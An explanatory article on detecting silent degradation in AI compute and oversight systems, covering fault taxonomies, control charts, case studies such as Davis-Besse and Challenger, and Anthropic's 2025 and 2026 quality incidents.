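# Monitoring and alarm design for silent degradation in AI compute and oversight systems

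## Silent faults and the parts of a monitoring system

Silent degradation is the gradual loss of function or safety margin in a system while no alarm sounds. A filter clogs, a sensor's readings drift from the true value, or a logging program stops recording one type of event, and the system keeps running. Operators usually discover the loss late, when they need the missing capacity or the system breaks down. The problem is familiar from power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, which have several layers of protection. One layer can stop working without affecting normal operation.

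In artificial intelligence (AI), the problem concerns both compute and oversight tooling. AI compute consists of the chips that train and run AI models, the machines that house the chips, and the power and cooling that keep them going. Oversight tooling consists of the logs, automated monitors, review queues and human checks that people use to keep track of what AI systems do. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into eleven layers according to where failures start. The bottom two layers, hardware (processors, memory, storage and the connections between them) and power supply, cover most of AI compute. The paper treats cooling as a protection for the hardware. Monitoring has its own layer, and the failures listed there include silent failure and undetected drift.

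### Fault, error and failure

Computer scientists who work on dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

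A memory cell that can no longer hold a 1 is faulty from the moment it breaks, but the fault has no effect while programs store only 0s in it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. When a program writes a 1 and the cell returns a 0, the fault becomes active and the machine holds a wrong number, which is an error. The program may overwrite that number before using it, in which case the error disappears without a trace. If the number enters a calculation and a user receives a wrong result, the system has failed.

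Months can therefore pass between a fault and a failure. Some faults need a particular condition to activate them, such as a load above a certain level, and the condition may be rare. A standby pump with a seized motor causes no trouble until the main pump stops. Redundancy, meaning more than one component able to do the same job, can also keep an error from reaching the user. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish protective redundancy, which designers add on purpose, from unintentional redundancy, which exists in almost any real system and may unexpectedly prevent failures. Unintentional redundancy is awkward to depend on because people who don't know it exists will not measure it or notice it shrink.

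A latent fault is a fault already present that stays hidden until a test or a real need reveals it. The failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For example, a backup sensor that has stopped measuring has failed, but for a plant whose main sensor still works, this is only a latent fault. A hardware problem can become a fault in an AI model in the same way. Lin and Zhang describe how a silent memory error can corrupt a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and so lead to systematic misclassification.

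### The monitoring chain

An invented example shows how monitoring works and where it fails. A cooling loop carries heat away from a row of AI machines that need 100 litres of coolant a minute. A pump drives the coolant through a filter, and a controller adjusts the pump's speed to keep the flow at 100, which takes 60 per cent of full speed when the filter is clean. The loop has a main flow sensor and a backup, and an alarm sounds if the measured flow drops below 85. The filter slowly clogs from the first day. In week 3 the backup sensor fails and its output freezes at 100.

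A chain of seven links connects the coolant to the technician who might change the filter, and any of them can fail silently. The links are a physical quantity, a sensor, a data link, a detection rule, an alarm display, a person and an action.

The problem may start with the choice of which physical quantity to measure. The resistance of the loop's filter is changing, but no instrument measures it. The sensors measure flow, which stays at 100 because the controller keeps raising the pump speed.

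A sensor turns the quantity into a signal. Its readings may drift slowly away from the true value, or it may freeze at a believable value, as the backup has. Everyone expects to see 100, whereas a reading of zero would have attracted attention. The data link carries the reading to a computer. Its silent fault is staleness, in which a display may keep showing the last value it received after messages stop arriving. Engineers guard against this with a heartbeat, a signal that a device sends regularly to show it is running. If the heartbeat stops, that triggers an alarm.

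A detection rule compares the reading with a limit. The limit may be wrong, or a technician may have switched the rule off for maintenance and forgotten to switch it back on. In the loop, the rule works as designed but still misses the clogging because it checks flow but not pump speed.

Strictly, an alarm is a signal that something is wrong and that a person must act within a limited time. It doesn't help if nobody has the screen open. The person may also be away, busy, or affected by alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, less often or not at all after many alarms that needed no action. Even a prompt and correct decision achieves nothing if the action fails, for instance because a standby pump won't start or the operator has no authority to shut the machines down.

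*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys research on robots and other AI systems that act through physical hardware. It lists several of these faults: sensor drift, out-of-date estimates of the system's state, communication delay and worn actuators (the motors and valves that carry out a command). It adds that human intervention gives limited protection when detection comes too late, or when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in. Applying the survey to a cooling plant or a queue of flagged AI outputs is an analogy, though a fairly close one, since all three have to detect a condition and get someone to act on it.

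When any link in the monitoring chain has a fault, operators see no alarm, just as they do when the plant is healthy. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the plant is healthy unless somebody has recently checked the chain. A proof test does this by deliberately testing whether standby or protective equipment still works.

A monitor can also raise a false alarm, an alarm that sounds when the condition it reports is absent. Avižienis and colleagues list this as one of two ways a detecting mechanism can fail; the other is missing a real loss of function. Engineers also need to know a monitor's coverage, the share of the equipment, faults or activity that it examines, and its recall, the share of real faults that it flags.

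People easily confuse coverage, the share of machines a test examines, with recall, the share of faulty machines it flags. Suppose that 50 machines in a data centre develop a certain fault in a year, and that a test program covers 80 per cent of all machines. If the faults are spread evenly, the program examines 40 of the faulty machines. Suppose it flags 36 of them, along with 20 healthy machines, which are false alarms. Its recall is 36/40, or 90 per cent, among the machines it examined, but 36/50, or 72 per cent, over the whole data centre, where the other 14 faults remain latent. A supplier could truthfully quote 90 per cent to a customer who cares only about recall over the whole data centre.

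### How small faults add up

A single minor fault seldom matters much. Minor faults become dangerous when they use up spare capacity, combine with a later fault, or change what staff regard as normal. All three happen at once in the cooling loop.

As the filter clogs, the controller uses up spare capacity by raising the pump speed two percentage points a week, from 60 per cent to 100 per cent over twenty weeks. The flow reading does not change. The loop delivers the same service in week 19 as in week 1, but it has almost no reserve left for a hot day or a heavier load. By keeping the flow constant, the controller protects the service but also hides the loss of reserve. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) made this point about protected systems in general, arguing that elaborate layers of defence make a system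 opaque to the people who control it.

From week 20 the pump is at full speed and the flow begins to fall. In week 22 the main sensor loses its connection, and the software switches to the backup, as designed, and logs the switch. The backup is frozen and still reads 100. Some weeks later the true flow falls below 85 with no alarm, and on a busy afternoon the machines overheat and shut down. The frozen sensor would have done no harm if the filter had been clean, and a working backup would have set off the alarm in time to change the filter.

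Accident researchers regard this pattern as typical. Cook (1998) argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that catastrophe in a heavily defended system requires multiple failures, and Reason described the causes of several disasters of the 1980s as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". Redundancy is the standard defence, but it is weaker if the duplicate parts share a power supply, software or calibration, because one cause can then disable them all (a common-mode failure).

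Reason also traced the waiting faults to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers. These decisions leave weaknesses in a system, which he called latent conditions, that may lie dormant for years before they combine with a local trigger. He had called them latent failures in 1990, but used the later name in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), where his examples included untrustworthy alarms and indicators. He contrasted them with active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. As Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues remark, most people now know the theory as the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident can happen only when the holes line up.

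Reason's evidence came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. At least 92 per cent were of human making, but operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of the total. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions in the organisation and its management. These figures support the claim that front-line staff are rarely the main source of trouble. They are weaker evidence of how long the causes had lain hidden, and they come from one industry some forty years ago.

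In the 1990 paper, Reason conceded that his comparison of latent failures to germs living in the body was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would have little value if investigators could recognise latent failures only in hindsight. By 2000 he was stating without such reservations that organisations can find and fix latent conditions before an accident. Their ability to do so in a particular plant depends largely on whether anybody tests equipment that appears to be working.

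A change in what staff regard as normal is harder to see from inside. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation repeatedly meet a departure from expected performance, find that no harm follows, and come to treat it as acceptable. Her case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the enlarged edition of her 1996 book, Vaughan (2016) describes earlier damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On a flight in January 1985, the coldest launch until then, hot gas eroded a primary ring so badly that it did not seal at all. The secondary ring held and the mission continued, and a year later *Challenger* launched in even colder air.

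No instrument reported the state of the O-rings in flight. Engineers could examine them only after the boosters came back, as Vaughan explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and each safe return seemed to confirm the latest repair. Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, sorts the warnings that engineers received before the accident into three kinds. Some were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by one with less damage or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur. The rest became routine, and their frequency suggested that the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA's formal launch reviews did not break the pattern, because the reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering data, and so the conclusion that the joint was safe to fly passed up the hierarchy along with the evidence for it.

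The presidential commission that investigated the accident instead saw the same history as one of schedule pressure and broken rules. Vaughan initially shared that view. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she gave it up in the thirteenth month of her research, when she found that actions she had taken for violations complied fully with NASA's rules. Her account draws on a very large archive, but it reconstructs one organisation's reasoning after the event. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after NASA had for years tolerated foam breaking off the fuel tank, fits the account well, but it is not quite independent confirmation because Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that drew the parallel.

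Expectations can drift in the same way without a rocket launch or schedule pressure. In the cooling loop, operators write down the pump speed on every shift and compare it with the day before. The difference is about 0.3 of a percentage point, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation in the reading. In week 10 the log entry looks like the previous day's, but the pump is running at 80 per cent. That is 20 points too high compared with the 60 per cent that the installers recorded when the filter was new.

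## Detecting slow change in noisy measurements

The cooling loop's operators missed the clogging because they compared each pump speed only with the previous one. Software can check the readings for them, but the two simplest detection rules are almost as bad at detecting slow change.

### Fixed limits and moving baselines

A fixed-limit alarm sounds when a reading passes a set value. Readings scatter even in a healthy plant, so engineers set the limit far enough from the normal value that scatter rarely reaches it. Drift within that margin triggers no alarm. The margin is often wider than scatter alone would require, because the same limit must also allow for hot days and heavy loads. If the loop's designers set the pump-speed limit at 90 per cent to allow for these conditions, the filter can clog for fifteen weeks without an alarm.

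Many monitoring programs compare each reading with a moving baseline, the average of recent readings. The baseline adjusts automatically to changes in season and load, and a sudden jump stands out against it. A slow fault, however, raises the baseline along with the readings, which makes the fault harder to detect.

Suppose that the daily pump speed scatters around its true level with a standard deviation (the typical size of a random deviation, written σ) of 2 percentage points. An alarm sounds if a reading is more than 6 points above the average of the previous seven days. The clogging filter adds 2/7 of a point a day, and the readings in the average are four days old on average, so the drift lifts each new reading only 4 × 2/7, or about 1.1 points, above the baseline. This gap is the same in week 2 and week 19, even though the pump is running 38 points above its original speed by week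 19. In general, if the baseline is the average of the previous w readings and the drift is d per reading, the gap is d(w + 1)/2. In the loop, the drift alone would reach the 6-point limit only with a window of 41 days or more.

The solution is a baseline that the fault cannot alter, such as the 60 per cent that the installers recorded. Legitimate changes, such as adding machines to the row, will also make this baseline out of date. Somebody then has to check that the loop is healthy before resetting it, because an automatic update would skip that check. Statisticians who monitor factories also separate setting the baseline from monitoring against it. In Phase I they estimate the mean and scatter of a process that they have shown to be stable, and in Phase II they compare new readings with those estimates.

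### Control charts

The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the first control chart in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the healthy mean μ and limits at μ ± 3σ. A reading outside the limits is a signal. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside the limits by chance.

The chart tests each reading separately. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, almost 98 per cent of readings still fall inside the limits, and a long run of slightly high values does not trigger an alarm. Engineers can add rules that detect such runs, but those rules also produce more false alarms. Two other charts combine each reading with earlier ones.

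One is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which dates from a 1959 paper by Roberts, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. It replaces each reading x(t) with a smoothed value

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1), starting from z(0) = μ.

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and so on down. Averaging cancels much of the scatter, so the limits can be tighter. They lie at

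μ ± Lσ√{[λ/(2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]},

where L sets the width. For λ = 0.2 the square root soon settles at 1/3, which puts the limits at about one standard deviation from the mean when L is close to 3.

The EWMA chart compares a smoothed value with a fixed mean, so a lasting drift accumulates in the smoothed value. A moving baseline may use the same smoothing formula, but it compares each new reading with the smoothed value, which subtracts most of the drift.

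The other chart is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + (x(t) − μ)/σ − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

The fraction expresses the reading's deviation in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k at every step makes the sum keep falling back to zero when the process is healthy. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long run of good readings from pushing the sum far below zero, which would delay detection of a later fault. A second, mirror-image sum detects downward shifts. The allowance is usually set to half the shift one wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A smaller k is better for detecting smaller shifts but slower to detect large ones.

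*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open statistics textbook, works through an example with fifteen simulated readings. The first seven come from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the mean is about 56.5 from the eighth reading on. The table gives rounded calculations for the first twelve readings, using k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

| Reading | x | (x − 50)/5 | CUSUM S | EWMA z |
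|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0.00 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 50.7 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 50.6 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 52.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 55.1 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 55.2 |
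| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 55.6 |

At reading 10, for example, the sum is 2.99 + 1.86 − 0.50 = 4.35. The sum passes h = 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the shift. The EWMA crosses its upper limit of about 54.9 at reading 10. No reading leaves the band from 35 to 65, so a Shewhart chart gives no signal.

A CUSUM also gives an estimate of the new mean, μ + σk + σS/N, where N is the number of readings since the sum was last zero. Here that is 50 + 2.5 + 5 × 5.91/11, or 55.2. This is somewhat too low because the sum happened to stay above zero from reading 2 onward, so the estimate includes six readings from before the shift. For the same reason, using the last zero to date the shift would put it six readings too early.

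### Run lengths

Statisticians compare the charts by average run length, the mean number of readings before a signal, because one set of simulated readings is not enough to rank them. When the process is healthy, this is the average interval between false alarms. When the process has shifted, it is the average delay before detection.

The calculation for a Shewhart chart is short. If each reading has a probability p of falling outside the limits, the average run length is 1/p. A healthy process gives 1/0.0027, or about 370. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations from the new mean, so p rises to 0.0228 and the run length falls to about 44. A CUSUM depends on its own past, so its run lengths require numerical methods. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these values:

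| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 |
| 0.5σ | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 |
| 1σ | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 |
| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM needs about 10 readings and the Shewhart chart about 44. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both. Bourazas states that a CUSUM with k set to half the shift detects that shift sooner than any other chart with the same false-alarm interval. Judging by the table, the CUSUM's advantage over a well-tuned EWMA is too small to matter in practice.

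It is useful to make the chart more sensitive just after a repair, because the repair may not have worked. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier proposed restarting the sum at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

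Run lengths count readings, so the time they cover depends on how often a plant takes readings. An interval of 465 readings is fifteen months at one a day and less than eight hours at one a minute. A data centre with 1,000 such charts and one reading a day on each would have about two false alarms a day, enough to start making staff less attentive. The figures also assume that the mean and standard deviation are known and that each reading is independent of the last. Temperatures taken a minute apart are correlated, so a chart tuned with the table would raise false alarms more often than the table implies. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by spacing the readings out or raising h.

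In the cooling loop, either a CUSUM chart or a fixed limit would have given enough warning. Ignoring scatter, a CUSUM with a mean of 60, σ = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 5 signals on day 12, when the pump is running at 63.4 per cent. A fixed three-sigma limit at 66 per cent signals on day 22. The pump does not reach full speed until day 140, so either signal leaves about four months to change the filter. The seven-day moving baseline signals only by chance.

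### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Oak Harbor, Ohio, had a fixed limit on leaks while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel. The lid, or head, was carbon steel 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) thick with a thin stainless steel lining, and the control rods passed through it in nickel alloy nozzles. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel quickly if it leaks out. On March 5, 2002, after workers had machined one of the nozzles for repair, it tipped as they withdrew their equipment. The steel beside it had corroded down to the lining, leaving a cavity with a surface of 20 to 30 square inches. There, the lining had been holding back the full pressure of the reactor, which it was not designed to do.

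The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage to the Davis-Besse reactor vessel head. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* identifies a long crack in nozzle 3 as the likely main source of the acid. It also describes the signs that staff saw over several years and how they explained each one.

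During the refuelling shutdowns of 1996 and 1998, staff found boric acid deposits on the head, some of them brown. They attributed the deposits to old leaks from flanges above the head, and the brown colour to age. According to the task force, they should have recognised the colour as a sign of corroding steel. The deposits had also grown between 1994 and 1998, even though the flanges were leaking little or not at all.

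Boric acid coated the air coolers in the reactor's containment building from November 1998, and staff had cleaned them 28 times by May 2001. The cleaning became routine, an example of what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. The engineer in charge told the task force that he started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as one was finished.

Boric acid and iron oxide clogged the filters in the radiation monitors that sampled the building's air for leaks. Such filters normally last a month, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but by June 1999 staff were replacing them more often. Staff installed large air filters in the building and moved the sampling points to places where the monitors' filters clogged less, though moving them seems to have made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. The company also asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when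 monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed in November 1999. From 1998 to 2002 the monitors became inoperable hundreds of times.

The fourth sign was the rate, tracked by operators, at which the reactor lost water through leaks they could not trace. This rate rose about tenfold in the last four months of 1998. It stayed below the limit of 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, but in April 1999 it passed the company's own criterion of 0.75. Staff then corrected a leak at the pressure relief valves and the rate fell below 0.3, which was still three to five times the average for 1995 to 1998. That average must therefore have been under 0.1 gallons a minute, less than a tenth of the limit. The task force noted that the plant had no criterion based on departures from the long-term average, which control charts are designed to detect.

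A chart would have shown in 1998 that something had changed, and after the valve repair that something was still wrong, but it would not have shown where. It might also have missed a cracked nozzle entirely, because tests had found that boric acid solutions could eat away about four inches of steel a year at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly. An inspection of the nozzles, which the NRC had requested after another plant found severe cracks in 2001, eventually led to the discovery.

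None of the explanations was absurd, although the iron oxide had to come from corroding steel somewhere. A spokesman for the owner, FirstEnergy, conceded to Nuclear Engineering International that the company had misjudged the deposits, but said that some of the leakage probably did come from a flange. Explaining each sign separately keeps staff from combining the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff think there is a 1 per cent chance of a cracked nozzle, and that each of the four signs is three times as likely with a crack as without one. One sign raises the probability to about 3 per cent. Four independent signs multiply the odds by 81 and raise it to about 45 per cent. Staff who dismiss each sign start again from 1 per cent every time, so their estimate never rises above about 3 per cent. The signs at Davis-Besse were not independent, since one leaking flange or valve could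 have produced several of them, so the real figure would be lower than 45 per cent.

The task force judged the event preventable. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that if the corroded area had failed, the consequences would have been within regulatory limits.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Davis-Besse had one reactor and one leak rate, whereas an AI company serves its models from many machines to millions of users and watches averages over all of them. A fault that badly affects a few requests may therefore hardly change the average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case in detail, in which three bugs worsened the answers of the company's Claude models between early August and mid-September 2025.

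The first was a routing error. From August 5, some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers being prepared to let the model read up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the system spread its load misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same server. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4, and it reached the last cloud platform on September 18.

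On August 25 Anthropic introduced the second bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

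The third bug had been a latent fault for months. When Claude writes, it computes a probability for each possible next token and picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes dropped out on TPUs because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed new code that dealt with the precision problem, and they removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This was an instance of the unintentional redundancy that Avižienis and colleagues describe, and because nobody knew the workaround gave this second protection, nobody noticed its loss.

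That bug was hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on how many requests the chips processed together, which operations ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. After user reports suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, Anthropic reversed the change on that model on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly slower.

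Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks missed the loss of quality that users were describing. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where the bugs appeared. The three bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

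User reports did not reveal the problem quickly either. The first ones, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaints, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping identify and isolate the bugs.

### Dilution in averages

The postmortem does not include how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the pass rates below are assumptions. Suppose the correct server answers 90 per cent of requests acceptably and a wrong server answers 60 per cent acceptably. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate is 0.992 × 90 + 0.008 × 60, or 89.76 per cent. The 30-point loss on misrouted requests lowers the average by only 0.24 points.

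The number of graded requests needed to detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, in each of two groups (before and after, say), is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.645 is for a one-sided 5 per cent test, which reports a drop in 5 per cent of cases where nothing has changed. The 0.842 gives 80 per cent power, so the test detects a real drop of this size four times in five. For a fall from 90 to 89.76 per cent, n is about 195,000 requests per group. If the engineers instead compare answers from the wrong servers with answers from healthy ones, the fall is from 90 to 60 per cent and n is 23. The formula is rough for such small groups and an exact test would need somewhat more requests, but the difference is still several thousandfold. When a fault affects a fraction f of the traffic, the drop in the average is proportional to f, so the required sample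 is roughly proportional to 1/f². In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16 per cent of traffic, about 580 requests per group would have been enough.

If a company grades 1,000 requests a day, the daily pass rate has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so a drop of 0.24 points is only a quarter of a standard deviation. A three-sigma Shewhart chart takes 281 days on average to signal a drop that small, and 370 days on average to give a false alarm when nothing has changed. A CUSUM chart is faster but still takes months, which is too slow to catch the routing error during the 24 days it stayed at its low initial level.

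Splitting the data by server group works far better than comparing overall averages, even when engineers do not know where to look. Suppose that traffic is spread evenly across 125 groups of servers and one group is faulty, so that the fault again affects 0.8 per cent of requests. Testing all 125 groups makes a false alarm more likely, so each test needs a stricter threshold of 0.05/125. This raises the sample to about 65 requests per group, or some 8,000 in all, whereas comparing two overall averages takes 390,000. Engineers find slow machines in the same way, by comparing each machine with its peers. The method requires the log to record which servers handled each graded request, and the company to grade answers from the servers that customers use. After the incident, Anthropic said that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the faulty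 routing.

Dilution also helps explain why users noticed first. Each user sees only their own answers, and sticky routing made some users' answers mostly bad. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Even without sticky routing, if 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 50 requests has a one-in-three chance of having at least one misrouted. The share of users affected would therefore have been a much larger number to monitor than the share of requests.

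### The regression of spring 2026

Half a year later, users again noticed a problem before the evaluations did. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products. The changes did not affect the underlying models or the API.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. It knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. It reversed the change on April 7 after complaints. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Engineers fixed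 the bug on April 10. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages short. This made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like the broad, inconsistent decline of the previous summer. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff often ran different versions of the program from the public ones.

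Weeks of testing had also found no problem with the instruction to be brief. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 per cent drop. If that means three percentage points from an assumed 90, the formula above gives about 1,400 graded tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks would lower that number, because differences in task difficulty would cancel out. The evaluation must also include the kind of work that the change harms, which the narrower set apparently did not.

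The 2025 bugs were in the servers and chips, whereas the new ones were in the product built on top of the models. The promised evaluations on production systems may well have improved matters for the servers and chips, but checks at that level gave little coverage of the product.

The way a model works can change while most of its tasks still succeed. Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed how Claude worked in 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards changing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but it describes largely the same symptoms.

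*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a similar case from a study by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output variety fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj uses "evaluation blindness" for any failure during which every measurement in use looks normal, and classifies 53 per cent of 36 public incidents as silent in this sense. That percentage is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because Bajaj, an independent researcher, gathered the incidents from court papers, regulatory filings and company postmortems, and the classification counts at least one type of failure as silent by definition.

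The paper's distinction between structural and incidental blindness is more useful. Blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable signal exists but nobody monitors it. By that standard, the blindness to Anthropic's routing error was probably incidental. Anthropic's servers had handled all the misrouted requests, and at the assumed pass rates, comparing a few dozen graded answers from each type of server would have revealed the fault in its first week, when the average had moved by a quarter of a point.

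## Hidden faults in the monitoring equipment

Anthropic's evaluations were working in 2025 but missed the bugs because of what they measured. Monitoring equipment can also fail completely, and operators may then assume that no alarms means the system is working properly.

On December 13, 1992, the operators of Salem Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, worked for about 90 minutes without their overhead annunciators and did not know it. Annunciators are panels of labelled windows that light up, with a sound, when something is wrong. According to the NRC (1993), someone on the shift had most likely typed the wrong keys at a workstation while a panel switch was in the wrong position. The annunciator computer then displayed no alarms while it waited for further commands that never came. The system was not designed to show that it had failed, and nobody had trained the operators to check.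 The loss had no safety consequences, because the operators did not happen to need the alarms.

Silence is stronger evidence of a fault when alarms normally sound often. Suppose a control room normally receives 40 routine alarms every 90 minutes, at random times. The chance of 15 minutes without an alarm is then e^(−40 × 15/90), or about one in 800, so an operator who hears nothing for that long has good reason to suspect the alarm system. A fire alarm that sounds once in ten years gives no such clue, because a silent month is normal whether or not it works. Only a test or a real emergency reveals a fault in equipment like this.

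### How long a fault stays hidden

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective device does not work when needed. If the device's faults are hidden, this probability depends on how often someone tests the device.

Suppose that a device develops faults at a constant rate λ and that a technician tests it at every interval T, repairing any fault found. If the device worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed by a time t afterwards is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. Its average is

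(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The same result follows from counting faults. About λT faults occur in each interval, and each one stays hidden for half an interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret the quantity both as the average probability that a safety function cannot respond and as the average fraction of a test interval during which the function is out of action.

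With one fault in ten years, λ is 0.1 a year. The average probability that the device has an undetected fault is then 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05, with yearly tests, and 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.004, with monthly tests. These figures use a straight-line approximation, which is much less accurate for long intervals. For yearly tests, the exact figure is 0.048. If nobody tests the device for ten years, the approximation gives 0.5 and the exact calculation gives 0.37. The probability also rises between tests, reaching nearly 0.1 the day before a yearly test.

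A fault that is obvious at once puts a device out of action only for as long as the repair takes. *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events* (Ibarra, 1993) counted 110 substantial losses of annunciators or plant computers at American reactors between January 1985 and March 1993, about 0.14 per reactor-year. Where the records gave a duration, annunciator losses lasted about two hours on average. If all the losses had been that short, the equipment would have been out of action for 17 minutes per reactor-year, or a probability of about 0.00003 at any given moment. If the losses had stayed hidden until a yearly test, that probability would have been 0.07, about 2,000 times higher.

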